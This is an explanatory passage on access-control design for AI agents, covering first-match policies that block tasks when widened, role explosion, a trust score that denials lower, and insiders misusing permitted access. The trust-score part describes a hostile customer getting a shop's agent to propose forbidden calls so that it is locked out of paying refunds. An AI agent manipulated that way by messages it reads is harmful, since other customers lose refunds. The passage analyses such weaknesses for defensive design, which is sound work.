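Making a policy more permissive can block a task that the old policy allowed. Suppose the first line of a policy allows one refund on order B, the second allows one refund on order A, and the software uses the first line that fits. An agent can refund A and then B. If someone widens the first line to cover either order, the refund on A uses up that line and the refund on B fails. The agent can now also refund A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 changes they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that kept existing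 tasks possible and none of the 30 that didn't.

Roles can multiply too. A shop with two job roles, 20 branches and five purposes would need 200 roles to cover every combination. Zhang, Zhang and Sandhu noted in *ROBAC* (2006) that role-based control doesn't scale well across several organisations. Apache Casbin's *OrBAC* describes a model in which a person's role depends on the organisation, so Ana could be a supervisor in Leeds and a clerk in York without any new roles. The shop can also keep its two roles and put the branch and the purpose in each grant. It would then be managing more detailed grants instead of more roles, and *LLMAC* (2026) lists the complexity of managing attributes and policies as the main drawback of attribute-based control.

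False denials can have lasting effects when the software counts them against the agent. AgentCap's trust score starts at 0.8 by default, and the sample policy requires at least 0.8 to send money. One denied call multiplies the score by 0.7, which gives 0.56. Each normal call then raises the score by 1 per cent of its remaining distance from 1, so the agent needs 79 normal calls before it can pay anyone again. After three denials in a row, the software locks the agent out. Suresh and Gao report that no legitimate request failed in their tests of the score, but a shop's agent reads messages from strangers. A hostile customer could get it to propose a few forbidden calls and so stop it from paying refunds to everyone else.

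Finally, a person with the right role can use it for the wrong purpose. Ana could refund 240 to a friend for a vase that never broke. If she records the damage claim herself, the role, the limit, the purpose and the payee all pass. As Sharma and Grossman acknowledge, access control can keep actions within the permissions but can't ensure that they are correct. Database users can also misuse permitted access. In an example from Fei, Jiang and colleagues, a user may not see salaries but may see hourly wages and hours worked, and their test doesn't cover what the user could calculate from those. The shop can make Ana's fraud harder by having the courier or the warehouse record the damage, because she would then need someone else to lie.
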